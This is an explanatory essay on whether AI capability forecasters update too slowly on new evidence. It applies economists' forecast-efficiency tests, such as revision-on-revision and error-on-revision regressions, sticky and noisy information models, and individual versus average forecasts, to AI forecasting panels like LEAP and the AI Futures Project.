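# Do AI Risk Forecasters Update Too Slowly on New Capability Evidence?

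## What it means to update too slowly

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) numerically estimate what AI systems will be able to do, when they will reach some milestone, and how likely they are to cause a given harm. Governments, companies and research funders base their plans partly on these estimates, so it matters whether forecasters revise them enough when new capability evidence arrives. Capability evidence is any result that shows what AI systems can do, such as a record score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Economists have studied the same question about professional forecasters of inflation and growth for about four decades, and much of their method applies to AI.

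People suspect that AI forecasters update too slowly mostly because their forecasts have missed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts against events and concluded that nearly every group had expected too little progress. But updating too slowly means changing a forecast too little in response to new evidence, and a miss alone doesn't show that this happened. A forecaster's estimate can be much too low even if they respond to each piece of news exactly as they should.

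### Who forecasts AI

The largest regular source of AI forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Each month it surveys more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) and some 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the questions are new each month. LEAP first repeated a question in the spring of 2026, nine months after asking it, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

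Other panels have met only once. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered long-term dangers including AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which respondents answer again after seeing the group's answers.

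On forecasting platforms, by contrast, participants can change their forecasts on any day. One of the most-cited questions on Metaculus, the best-known platform for AI forecasts, is when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Small modelling groups also publish forecasts, which they derive from explicit models of AI progress. The most prominent, the AI Futures Project, aims to revise its forecasts every quarter.

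AI systems have recently begun making forecasts too. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that publishes the median answer of four leading models on the chance of various catastrophes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus and found a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

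These sources publish at very different intervals, which makes it harder to compare how quickly they update. A LEAP answer may have stood unchanged for nine months only because nobody asked the question again.

### Revisions and errors

A forecast is a numerical prediction of something that will have a definite outcome. It can be the probability of an event by some date, a benchmark score, or the date of a milestone. The *forecast revision* is the new forecast minus the previous forecast of the same quantity. The *forecast error* is the outcome minus the forecast. For a probability forecast, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

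A negative revision to a forecast date means the forecaster now expects the event sooner. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" (an AI for which a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up AI coding) from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecaster who underestimates AI will therefore tend to have positive errors on benchmark scores and negative errors on dates.

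The forecasts being compared must also be "of the same quantity". By November the group was reporting mainly on a different milestone, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", so subtracting the April date for the earlier milestone from the November date for the new one would not show how far the group had updated.

Forecasters *underreact* when they revise by less than the evidence warrants, and their later revisions then tend to go in the same direction. If they *overreact* by revising too much, later revisions tend to reverse. We can't tell which has happened from the size of a revision alone. When LEAP repeated a question about the impact of AI by 2040 after nine months, the experts' mean answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. To judge whether that 0.20 increase was too small, we would need to know how much the news from those months should have changed the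 answer.

### Why the next revision should average zero

A forecaster who uses evidence fully does not expect their next revision to raise or lower their forecast on average. If they expect what they learn over the next month to raise it on average, they already have a reason to raise it today. With this rule, researchers can study updating without first deciding how much each piece of news should have changed a forecast.

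The formal derivation takes one line. Let *X* be the quantity, *I*₁ what the forecaster knows now, and *I*₂ what they will know later, which includes everything in *I*₁. The best forecast at each time is the expected value of *X* given what the forecaster then knows, so that *F*₁ = E[*X* | *I*₁] and *F*₂ = E[*X* | *I*₂]. By the law of iterated expectations, the present average of a later, better-informed average is simply the present average:

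E[*F*₂ | *I*₁] = E[ E[*X* | *I*₂] | *I*₁ ] = E[*X* | *I*₁] = *F*₁

The expected revision, E[*F*₂ − *F*₁ | *I*₁], is therefore zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability that an AI system will pass some demanding test by the end of next year, and a related benchmark result is due in June. The chance of a strong June result is 70% if AI is on course to pass the test and 20% if it is not, so the overall chance of a strong result is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 25%. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the forecast should rise to 28% after a strong result (0.07 / 0.25) or fall to 4% after a weak one (0.03 / 0.75). The average of these two possible forecasts, weighted by their likelihood, is 0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 4% = 10%, the same as the original forecast, because the 18-point rise is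 three times as large as the 6-point fall but a third as likely.

Another forecaster might start at the same 10% but move only half as far, to 19% after a strong result and 7% after a weak one. The average revision in June is still zero, so checking only that average would not reveal the problem. As the forecaster absorbs the news, the 19% rises toward 28% and the 7% falls toward 4%, so anyone who saw the June revision could have predicted the direction of the next one. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) defines an efficient forecast as one in which neither errors nor revisions correlate with past revisions. Economists test for such correlations with regressions.

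The rule allows a forecast to move in the same direction many times in a row, and its rises and falls can differ in size. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe first. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, an observer should put his chances of winning at 12.5%, then 25%, 50% and finally 100% as each week passes without a gaffe. Every revision on that path is upward and correct, because the rare path of steady rises balances the many paths on which the forecast drops to zero. With many weeks and a tiny weekly risk, the steps become very small. The probability that AI causes a stated harm by 2030 can similarly drift downward through quiet months.

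One forecaster's record on one question cannot establish underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single sequence of probabilities can move so much that rational updating becomes an implausible explanation, but no single sequence can be too smooth, because some pattern of evidence would have made it reasonable. Underreaction is even harder to judge in forecasts of dates. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which gives a scale for judging whether movements are large, but a median date alone has no such scale.

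A short run of revisions in the same direction proves little, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts show. Its April, August and November 2026 revisions all moved toward sooner dates, though *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the August change as slight. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would agree about one time in four. The November revision was large. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, implied that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up that large by November a probability under 4%. Forecasters should occasionally see events they gave a 4% chance, and should revise their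 forecasts a lot when they do.

Some philosophers doubt that the rule always applies. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst points out that people can often foresee which way their political opinions will harden, which violates the martingale property. Dorst argues that such foreseeable change can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is reasonable to be unsure what to conclude from it. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes this mechanism. Capability evidence is often ambiguous in Dorst's sense, so the dispute has some bearing on AI. Even so, a forecaster who can see that their estimate will probably rise, but leaves it unchanged, is publishing a number they expect to be out of date.

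### Four faults that look alike

A forecaster may miss because the starting forecast was too low, the response to news was too small, the forecaster was overconfident, or the stated numbers contained random noise. A forecaster may also miss through bad luck, which is no fault. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a benchmark on which models scored lower than forecasters had expected, notes that this might be random chance, and advises forecasters as a whole not to change their views much because of it.

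Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published a forecast that may well have started too low, but Cotra responded quickly to new evidence. The forecast was of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In January 2026 the best measured figure for software tasks, at 50% success, was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. A new model then scored about 12 hours, and on March 5, seven weeks after publishing the forecast, Cotra wrote that it already felt much too conservative. It is less clear how large the update should have been, because the 95% confidence interval for the new model's score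 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Two forecasters can miss by the same amount even if one responded only slightly to new evidence. Suppose two people are forecasting a benchmark score for December, and in June a laboratory discloses a method that adds 20 points, which neither had allowed for.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| January forecast | 40 | 50 |
| Revision that the June news warrants | +20 | +20 |
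| Revision made in June | +20 | +10 |
| June forecast | 60 | 60 |
| December outcome | 80 | 80 |
| Error of the June forecast | +20 | +20 |

Both forecasts miss by 20 points, but only B updated too slowly. If B had fully used the June news, B's forecast would have been 70 and the error half as large. A had already fully used that news, so A would have needed a better starting point or more evidence to do better. We can distinguish the two cases only if we have the January forecasts.

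In real data, slow updating is harder to distinguish from a low starting forecast, because both can produce a run of revisions in one direction. A forecaster who initially underestimates AI progress will see repeated results above their forecasts, and may update correctly on each one. Averaging over many unrelated questions helps, since some starting forecasts will be too low and others too high. But AI questions are related. A single burst of progress can push dozens of benchmarks above their forecasts at once, and those errors amount to little more than one observation.

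Overconfidence means claiming more certainty than one has grounds for, by giving ranges that are too narrow or probabilities too close to 0 or 1. An overconfident forecaster can still have a good median. Overconfidence can also cause underreaction, because people who feel sure of their view give new evidence little weight. In the standard textbook model, the weight on a new measurement is *v* / (*v* + *s*), where *v* is the variance of the forecaster's prior belief and *s* is the variance of the measurement's noise. If the two are equal, the forecast should move halfway toward the measurement. In that case, a forecaster who understates *v* by a factor of four will move only a fifth of the way.

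Noise in a forecaster's answers can look like overreaction. Suppose someone believes 10% throughout but answers 10%, then 13% on a careless day, then 10% again. The revisions are +3 and −3 percentage points, as if the forecaster had overreacted and then corrected. In general, an error in one answer shifts the revision to that answer and the revision after it by equal amounts in opposite directions, so noise in a panel's answers can mask real underreaction.

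There is good evidence that individual forecasters can change their probabilities too much. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*). For an efficient forecaster, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty; in the June example above, both come to 0.0108. Among more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Large random errors in the answers could inflate this figure, although Augenblick and Rabin suggest that errors of that size should themselves count as a failing. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that forecasters update too slowly.

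### Calibration is not efficiency

Forecasters usually earn their reputation by *calibration*, which means that events they give probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time. *Forecast efficiency* is a stricter standard. It requires that nobody can predict a forecaster's errors or later revisions from what the forecaster already knew.

Suppose two forecasters answer 100 separate questions like the June example. One ignores the June results and says 10% on every question from start to finish. Ten of the events happen, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The other updates efficiently, saying 28% on the 25 questions with a strong result, where seven events happen, and 4% on the other 75, where three happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but gives readers a much better idea of which events to expect. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between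 probability and outcome, is therefore lower (better) for the efficient forecaster, at 0.0792 compared with 0.0900. The errors of the forecaster who ignored the results were also predictable in June, because events happened 18 percentage points more often than forecast after strong results and 6 points less often after weak ones.

The forecaster who moves halfway looks worse on calibration than the one who never moves, because events they give 19% happen 28% of the time. A check that uses only past forecasts also won't detect the problem in a forecaster who never revises, because there are no past revisions to correlate with anything. Detecting that someone ignores news altogether requires including the news itself in the check.

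Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that forecasters update quickly. *The knowability of the future*, an analysis of about one million resolved prediction-market contracts, found that events occurred at close to the rates implied by market prices, over horizons from hours to years. This result doesn't show how quickly prices adjusted to each piece of news.

Even calibration is hard to establish for AI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and the forecasts that have resolved may mislead. A question such as "will this happen by 2035?" can resolve yes on any day but no only at the deadline, so for years every such question that resolves will be a yes, and the forecasters' probabilities will look too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for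 unscheduled events* (2025) documents this effect on Metaculus, where 35 early-resolving events among 2,018 visibly shifted the calibration curve. AI questions with distant deadlines are especially prone to this bias.

### Why delay matters

Slow updating causes harm when someone acts on the forecast. Suppose an agency will require extra safety testing once the forecast probability of some dangerous capability passes 20%. In the June example, a strong result should raise the forecast to 28% and trigger the tests. A forecaster who moves only halfway reports 19%, so the agency waits for the next round.

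The harm from that wait depends on how fast the technology moves. In its April update, the AI Futures Project estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every four to four and a half months. At the slower rate, the length of task that AI can complete quadruples in nine months, the gap between LEAP's two rounds of the same question. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend agreeing in advance on observable events that would trigger a new assessment. Faster revision has a drawback too, because an agency that follows every noisy result will impose measures and then withdraw them.

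## How economists measure slow revision

Economists look for slow revision by testing whether the revisions and errors in long series of forecasts were predictable. They mainly use two regressions. The revision-on-revision test relates each revision to the one before it, and the error-on-revision test relates each forecast error to the revision that preceded it. Economists developed both for subjects such as inflation and growth, where panels of forecasters have answered the same questions every quarter for decades.

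### Successive forecasts of one event

Nordhaus used repeated forecasts of one fixed event, such as a country's growth in a given calendar year, so every change in the forecast was a true revision. Many surveys instead collect forecasts for a period that shifts with each survey, such as inflation over the next twelve months. Those forecasts can change from one quarter to the next simply because they cover different months.

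The test is a regression of each revision on the previous one:

revision = constant + slope × previous revision + residual

The slope is zero for efficient forecasters. A positive slope indicates underreaction, and a negative slope indicates overreaction. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the macroeconomy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests. If the forecasters had been efficient, only about half of the correlations would have been positive. The tests were probably not independent, since a single oil shock can move oil prices, energy use and growth together, but a result this lopsided is unlikely to be due to chance.

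A positive correlation shows that revisions were predictable. To convert the correlation into a speed of updating, economists needed a model of how information reaches forecasters.

### When some forecasters have old information

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) derives the error-on-revision test from two such models. One is the "sticky information" model, which Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed in 2002. In this model, a share λ of forecasters keep their old information each quarter, while the rest learn all available information and forecast efficiently. λ is the panel's information rigidity.

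Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the panel's average forecasts of *X* in two successive quarters, and let *E*₂ be the forecast that someone with full information would make in the second quarter. Chance decides who updates, so the people who do not are a cross-section of the panel, and their average forecast is still *F*₁. The new average is therefore a weighted mix:

*F*₂ = (1 − λ)*E*₂ + λ*F*₁

Rearranging this gives the distance that the average still has to travel:

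*E*₂ − *F*₂ = [λ / (1 − λ)] × (*F*₂ − *F*₁)

The outcome *X* differs from *E*₂ only because of later news, *u*, which nobody could have predicted. Adding *u* to both sides turns the left-hand side into the forecast error:

*X* − *F*₂ = [λ / (1 − λ)] × (*F*₂ − *F*₁) + *u*

A regression of errors on revisions thus has a slope of λ/(1 − λ). If the estimated slope is β, then λ = β/(1 + β), and forecasters update on average once every 1 + β quarters.

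Suppose the average inflation forecast is 2%, news arrives that warrants 4%, and λ is 0.5. If no further news arrives and inflation turns out to be 4%, the average forecast closes half of the remaining gap to 4% each quarter.

| | Average forecast | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2.00% | | 2.00 |
| First quarter | 3.00% | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second quarter | 3.50% | +0.50 | 0.50 |
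| Third quarter | 3.75% | +0.25 | 0.25 |

After the news, each error equals the revision just made, so the error-on-revision slope is 1. Each revision is half the previous one, so the revision-on-revision slope is 0.5. Both slopes describe the same speed of updating, so anyone comparing studies has to check which test produced each slope. They also have to check the length of the period, because a λ of 0.5 per quarter is equivalent to about 0.79 per month (0.79³ ≈ 0.5).

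### When everyone sees a blurred signal

In the other model, "noisy information", which economists associate with Michael Woodford and Christopher Sims, every forecaster updates every quarter but nobody observes the economy exactly. Each sees the truth plus some noise, and gives this signal a weight *G* between 0 and 1. One example of *G* is the weight *v* / (*v* + *s*) in the textbook formula for combining a prior belief with a new measurement.

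If the noise differs from person to person, it cancels out when we average over a large panel. The average forecast is then

*F*₂ = *GX* + (1 − *G*)*F*₁

It follows that the revision, *F*₂ − *F*₁, equals *G*(*X* − *F*₁), and the error, *X* − *F*₂, equals (1 − *G*)(*X* − *F*₁). Dividing the second by the first gives

*X* − *F*₂ = [(1 − *G*) / *G*] × (*F*₂ − *F*₁)

When the forecast is for a later date than the signal, shocks in between add an unpredictable term, as *u* did above, but the slope stays the same. The result is the sticky-information equation with 1 − *G* in place of λ. A slope of 1 could mean that half of the panel missed the news, that everyone gave it half weight, or that the panel's members know their published numbers are out of date but dislike changing them. We cannot tell which from the regression alone.

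### How slow the average forecast is

In the working-paper version of their article, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) first applied the test to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly forecasts since 1968. They compared the mean forecast of inflation over the current and next three quarters with the inflation figure available a year after the forecast period. Over 157 quarters between 1969 and 2010, the slope was 1.23 (standard error 0.50), which implies a λ of about 0.55. This means that forecasters update every six to seven months in the sticky-information model, or give new information a little less than half the weight in their forecasts in the noisy-information model.

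The estimate is imprecise even with four decades of data. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.25 to 2.2, which corresponds to a range from one update every four months to one every ten months.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko then pooled forecasts of other variables, such as output, unemployment and interest rates, made different numbers of quarters ahead. The table gives their slopes, with the rigidity and updating interval that each slope implies.

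| Forecasts | Slope (standard error) | Implied λ | Months between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation, 1969–2010 | 1.23 (0.50) | 0.55 | 6.7 |
| Five US variables, 1968–2010 | 0.39 (0.18) | 0.28 | 4.2 |
| Thirteen US variables, 1982–2010 | 0.65 (0.19) | 0.40 | 5.0 |
| Five variables in twelve countries, 1989–2010 | 0.69 (0.14) | 0.41 | 5.1 |

The well-known inflation estimate is the highest and least precise of the four. The pooled estimates suggest that the average forecast moves about 60% to 70% of the way to its full-information value within a quarter. The slope was positive in all twelve countries, ranging from about 0.3 in Canada to almost 1 in Spain.

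Older tests could miss slow revision. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar (2018), in *The Formation of Expectations, Inflation, and the Phillips Curve*, list four traditional checks on survey forecasts: that they are unbiased, that they depend on a variable's past values in the same way the variable itself does, that their errors are unrelated to information available at the time, and that forecasts made at different dates are consistent with each other. The US inflation forecasts passed a simple version of the first check, because their errors were unrelated to the level of the forecast. They failed the third, but a researcher who tries enough economic variables will always find one that predicts the errors by chance. The error-on-revision test reduces this risk because the theory specifies in advance which variable to use.

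The theory also predicts that once we know the revision, no other information available at the time will help to predict the error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko checked this with four variables that earlier researchers had found to predict inflation errors. Past inflation, interest rates and oil prices no longer helped to predict the error once the regression included the revision, but unemployment still helped somewhat. When unemployment was high, inflation tended to come in below the forecast. That result may be a statistical accident, or forecasters may also have misjudged how unemployment affects prices, which neither model allows for.

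A different method gives a similar result. In *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008) identified shocks to the US economy, including changes in oil prices, technology and monetary policy, and tracked the average forecast error after each. After a shock that raised inflation, forecasts stayed too low for several quarters, and the errors faded steadily, halving in six months to a year. This is somewhat slower than the regression on inflation forecasts implies, since with a λ of 0.55 the gap would halve in about three and a half months. The comparison is rough because the size of the errors also depends on how inflation develops after a shock.

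### Which model fits better

Sticky information implies the same λ for every variable, because a forecaster who updates learns about inflation, output and interest rates at once. With noisy information, forecasters should respond faster to news about variables that are measured clearly and whose changes last. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's 2010 estimates favour noisy information on this point. Rigidity differed across the thirteen US variables by much more than chance would explain. It was lower for more persistent variables and generally higher for noisier ones, and persistence and noise together accounted for 20% to 30% of the variation across countries and variables.

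Their 2008 results are more evenly balanced between sticky and noisy information. Errors faded at similar rates after different kinds of shock, as sticky information predicts, whereas forecasters with noisy information would be expected to pay more attention to the shocks that matter most. Professional forecasts also caught up with actual inflation no faster than consumers' forecasts did. But sticky information implies that forecasters should disagree more after a shock, because some have heard the news and others have not. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found this rise only among consumers after oil shocks.

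The evidence as a whole leans towards the noisy-information model, and the behaviour of individual forecasters also supports it. If that model is right, a single figure for how slowly a panel updates is of limited use, because the speed depends on what the panel is forecasting and how good the signals are.

How quickly forecasters revise may also depend on the forecast's horizon. The Bank of Canada paper *Beating the "pros" with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts* estimates that rigidity in US professional inflation forecasts rises from near zero for quarters that have already ended to 0.81 for those more than two quarters away. Coibion and Gorodnichenko used a simpler method and did not find a reliable difference between horizons in the US survey.

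### Tests that need no outcome

An economist can estimate the same rigidity without waiting for the outcome. In the sticky-information model, the third average forecast is *F*₃ = (1 − λ)*E*₃ + λ*F*₂. Subtracting the matching equation for *F*₂ gives

*F*₃ − *F*₂ = λ(*F*₂ − *F*₁) + (1 − λ)(*E*₃ − *E*₂)

The last term is the revision that a fully informed forecaster would make, which is unpredictable. Regressing each revision on the previous one therefore gives a slope of λ, or 1 − *G* in the noisy-information model. This is Nordhaus's regression, and we can now use its slope to measure how quickly forecasters update.

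Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, tested whether revisions correlate with earlier ones in forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries between 1989 and 2010. The forecasts came from a monthly survey by Consensus Economics, which collects up to 24 successive forecasts of growth in each calendar year. The researchers measured revisions over three months because some forecasters update only quarterly, so monthly revisions would include many zeros. They compared only revisions that did not overlap, because revisions that share months would correlate even if the forecasters were efficient.

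The slope was about 0.5 for both advanced and emerging economies, which implies an update every six months. When Dovern and colleagues allowed rigidity to vary with the forecast horizon, the slope just before the end of the target year was 0.37 for advanced economies and 0.41 for emerging ones. It was highest around the turn of the year, reaching 0.94 for advanced economies in forecasts made 13 months before the end of the target year, so a revision at that point was usually followed by another almost as large. They suggest one possible reason is that forecasters shift their attention to the next year at about that time.

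These estimates are close to those from the error-on-revision test and come from many more countries. The test that produced them does not use outcomes, so it also suits questions that will not resolve for years, including many of the important ones about AI, but it needs at least three forecasts of the same quantity.

### Recessions and sudden shocks

Forecasters seem to be especially slow when a recession begins. Dovern and colleagues' main estimates exclude the forecasts of 2009 growth that economists made in December 2008, a few months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. When they included these forecasts, the slope for advanced economies at that horizon rose above 1, which is too high to be the share of forecasters with old information. A slope above 1 means that revisions tended to be followed by even larger revisions in the same direction, so forecasters were falling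 further behind events. Dovern and colleagues call this an extreme case of a general tendency for revisions to become more predictable in recessions. Downward revisions in their data were also rarer than upward ones, but larger.

In a 2010 paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated the slope separately for each quarter of the US survey and traced its average path after the start of a recession. Rigidity was high at first and then declined. After one to two years they could not distinguish it from zero, and it stayed low for about two years before rising again. This suggests that forecasters are slow to recognise a recession but follow the economy closely once they have. The exact timing is uncertain because the US had only seven recessions in this period. It also does not quite match the December 2008 result, which came a year after the US recession began.

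Forecasters may revise without delay after a shock that nobody can miss. In August 2001, the consensus forecast for US growth in the year to early 2002 was about 2%. It fell to −0.5% in a special survey after the September 11 attacks, and by February forecasters had raised it substantially. Across the twelve countries, the error-on-revision slope for the three quarters after the attacks was close to zero. In the US survey it was negative, which indicates overreaction.

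These episodes suggest that forecasters respond faster to a sudden, obvious event than to evidence that builds up through many ambiguous reports. But the attacks were one event, and a panel could respond quickly to one dramatic piece of news and still be slow in general.

### Changing data and shared mistakes

The result of the error-on-revision test depends on which version of the outcome data we use. Statistical agencies revise growth and inflation figures for years, sometimes because they changed a definition. A forecaster in 1985 could not have anticipated a definition introduced in 1995, so comparing the forecast with today's figures would count that change as a forecast error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko therefore used the figures available one year later. Dovern and colleagues could not have done this for every country, because some older versions of the data do not survive in usable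 form. This was a large part of the revision-on-revision test's appeal.

Shared noise is harder to deal with. The noisy-information derivation assumed that individual mistakes cancel out in the average, but forecasters read many of the same reports. If the signals of all forecasters contain a common error *w*, the equation becomes

*X* − *F*₂ = [(1 − *G*) / *G*] × (*F*₂ − *F*₁) − *w*

A misleadingly high report raises the revision and then makes the error negative, which pushes the estimated slope down. A benchmark score that every AI forecaster reads and that later proves inflated would have the same effect. The test can therefore overstate the weight forecasters give to new information. If all the noise is shared, every forecaster has the same information and uses it correctly, so the slope is zero even though *G* is below 1. Zero is the correct result for a test of efficiency, because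 nobody could have done better with what they knew.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko re-estimated the slope with instrumental variables to check whether shared noise had distorted their results. Here, the method uses only the part of each revision that earlier data could predict, which a new common error cannot affect. The results were nearly identical, so shared noise is probably not a serious problem for the inflation forecasts.

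### A slope that will not hold still

The slope changes from one period to another, which is the most serious challenge to these estimates. Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, repeated the test on US inflation forecasts and found a slope of 1.01 (standard error 0.46) for 1970 to 2019. When they started the sample in 1983, after the high inflation of the 1970s, the slope fell to 0.11 (0.22), indistinguishable from zero. The slope for output growth fell less, from 0.72 to 0.51.

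*Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* describes similar results from Tabor's joint work with Roman Frydman. Tabor and Frydman estimated an inflation slope of 1.12 (0.60) for the 1970s and 0.07 (0.14) for 1980 to 2019. When they let a statistical procedure choose the break points, the slope was significantly positive only from 1972 to early 1974.

Researchers disagree about when the slow updating happened. Joshua Stillwagon's 2026 study in *Economics Letters* also searched for breaks in the inflation data and, according to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), found that the average forecast underreacted only after 1999. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had concluded that rigidity fell to a low point in 1983–84 and then rose as the economy became calmer, perhaps because forecasters had less reason to pay attention. Some of the conflict may come from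 differences in data and method, since Coibion and Gorodnichenko's series combined inflation with other variables. Hajdini and Kurmann's ten-year rolling estimates for inflation were significantly positive in two separate periods, the 1970s and the 1990s to mid-2000s, so two methods of finding breaks could each pick out a different one. The studies agree that the full-sample slope for inflation averages over periods that differed a great deal.

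Hajdini and Kurmann also show that a positive slope can arise even when every forecaster is fully informed and rational. Suppose some news will raise inflation by 4 points if the current regime continues and by 1 point if it ends, and the regime has a 70% chance of continuing. An efficient forecaster raises the forecast by 3.1 points (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1). If the regime continues, the forecast is 0.9 points too low, and the error is 0.29 times the revision. If it ends, the forecast is 2.1 points too high, and the error is −0.68 times the revision. The two errors cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. But regimes can last for many years, and if the current one lasts throughout the sample, the regression will show underreaction. Economists call this a "peso problem", after the years when currency traders correctly allowed for a devaluation of the Mexican peso that had not yet happened.

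To test whether regime changes could explain the actual estimates, Hajdini and Kurmann then simulated a standard model of the US economy with changing monetary policy and fully informed forecasters. They could not decisively reject the model based on the observed slopes. But it did not reproduce how those slopes rose and fell over time, and Hajdini and Kurmann do not conclude that real forecasters are fully informed.

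AI forecasters face the same difficulty. Many of them give some probability to a slowdown in progress, for example because computing power or data might run short. As long as no slowdown comes, they will raise their forecasts after each strong result by less than hindsight would justify, even if they gave a slowdown the correct probability. Researchers cannot distinguish this from slow updating using only a few years of uninterrupted progress.

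## Why an average forecast can be slow when its members are not

Most of the evidence for slow revision comes from average forecasts. But an average can move too little even when every forecaster revises correctly, because each has evidence that the others have not seen. We need individual forecasts to tell whether the forecasters are slow or only their average is.

### What an average leaves out

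Suppose inflation next year will be either 0% or 4%, with equal probability, so every member of a large panel forecasts 2%. Each member then gets a private reading that is either 2 points too high or 2 points too low, with equal probability. Inflation will in fact be 4%, so half the panel gets a reading of 6% and the other half gets 2%. A reading of 6% is possible only if inflation will be 4%, so those forecasters move to 4%. A reading of 2% fits both outcomes equally well, so the others correctly stay at 2%. Everyone has moved halfway from the old forecast to their own reading, and the panel's average is 3%.

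| | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|
| **Inflation will be 4%** | | |
| Members who read 6% | +2 | 0 |
| Members who read 2% | 0 | +2 |
| Average forecast | +1 | +1 |
| **Inflation will be 0%** | | |
| Members who read 2% | 0 | −2 |
| Members who read −2% | −2 | 0 |
| Average forecast | −1 | −1 |

Members who revised make no error, and members who did not revise are as likely to be too high as too low. A member's revision therefore doesn't predict that member's error, and the error-on-revision slope for individuals is zero. But the error of the average always equals its revision, so the slope for the average is 1, as if half the panel had missed the news. These slopes stay the same if inflation and the readings are normally distributed, as long as a reading is exactly as uncertain as the old forecast.

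This is an example of the noisy-information model. Each member allows for noise in their own reading, but the noise cancels out across members, so the average forecast moves too little. Anyone who could see all the readings would average them and forecast 4%. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, by Broer and Kohlhas, explains slow averages in economic surveys the same way.

### Evidence that individuals overreact

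If this were the whole explanation, individual forecasters' errors would be unpredictable. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of major financial institutions. Each has about 40 participants at a time. The surveys provided 22 series of quarterly forecasts for variables such as output, prices, unemployment and interest rates, the longest running from 1968 to 2016. For each series, the researchers regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions, first using the average forecast and then pooling all individual forecasts.

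The slope for the average forecast was positive in 17 of the 22 series, which indicates underreaction. The slope for individual forecasters was negative in 14, which indicates overreaction, and was below the slope for the average forecast in all 22. The table shows seven of the series, all from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with standard errors in brackets.

| Forecast | Slope for the average | Slope for individuals |
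|---|---|---|
| GDP price inflation | 1.41 (0.21) | 0.18 (0.13) |
| Unemployment | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.34 (0.12) |
| Industrial production | 0.71 (0.30) | −0.16 (0.09) |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 (0.25) | 0.27 (0.10) |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 (0.21) | −0.22 (0.07) |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 (0.27) | −0.19 (0.10) |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 (0.23) | −0.59 (0.07) |

Some of the 22 series move closely together, so the count of 14 is weaker evidence than it looks. Individuals also clearly underreacted on unemployment and short-term interest rates. Still, so many of the slopes differ from zero that the forecasters cannot have been using their own information efficiently.

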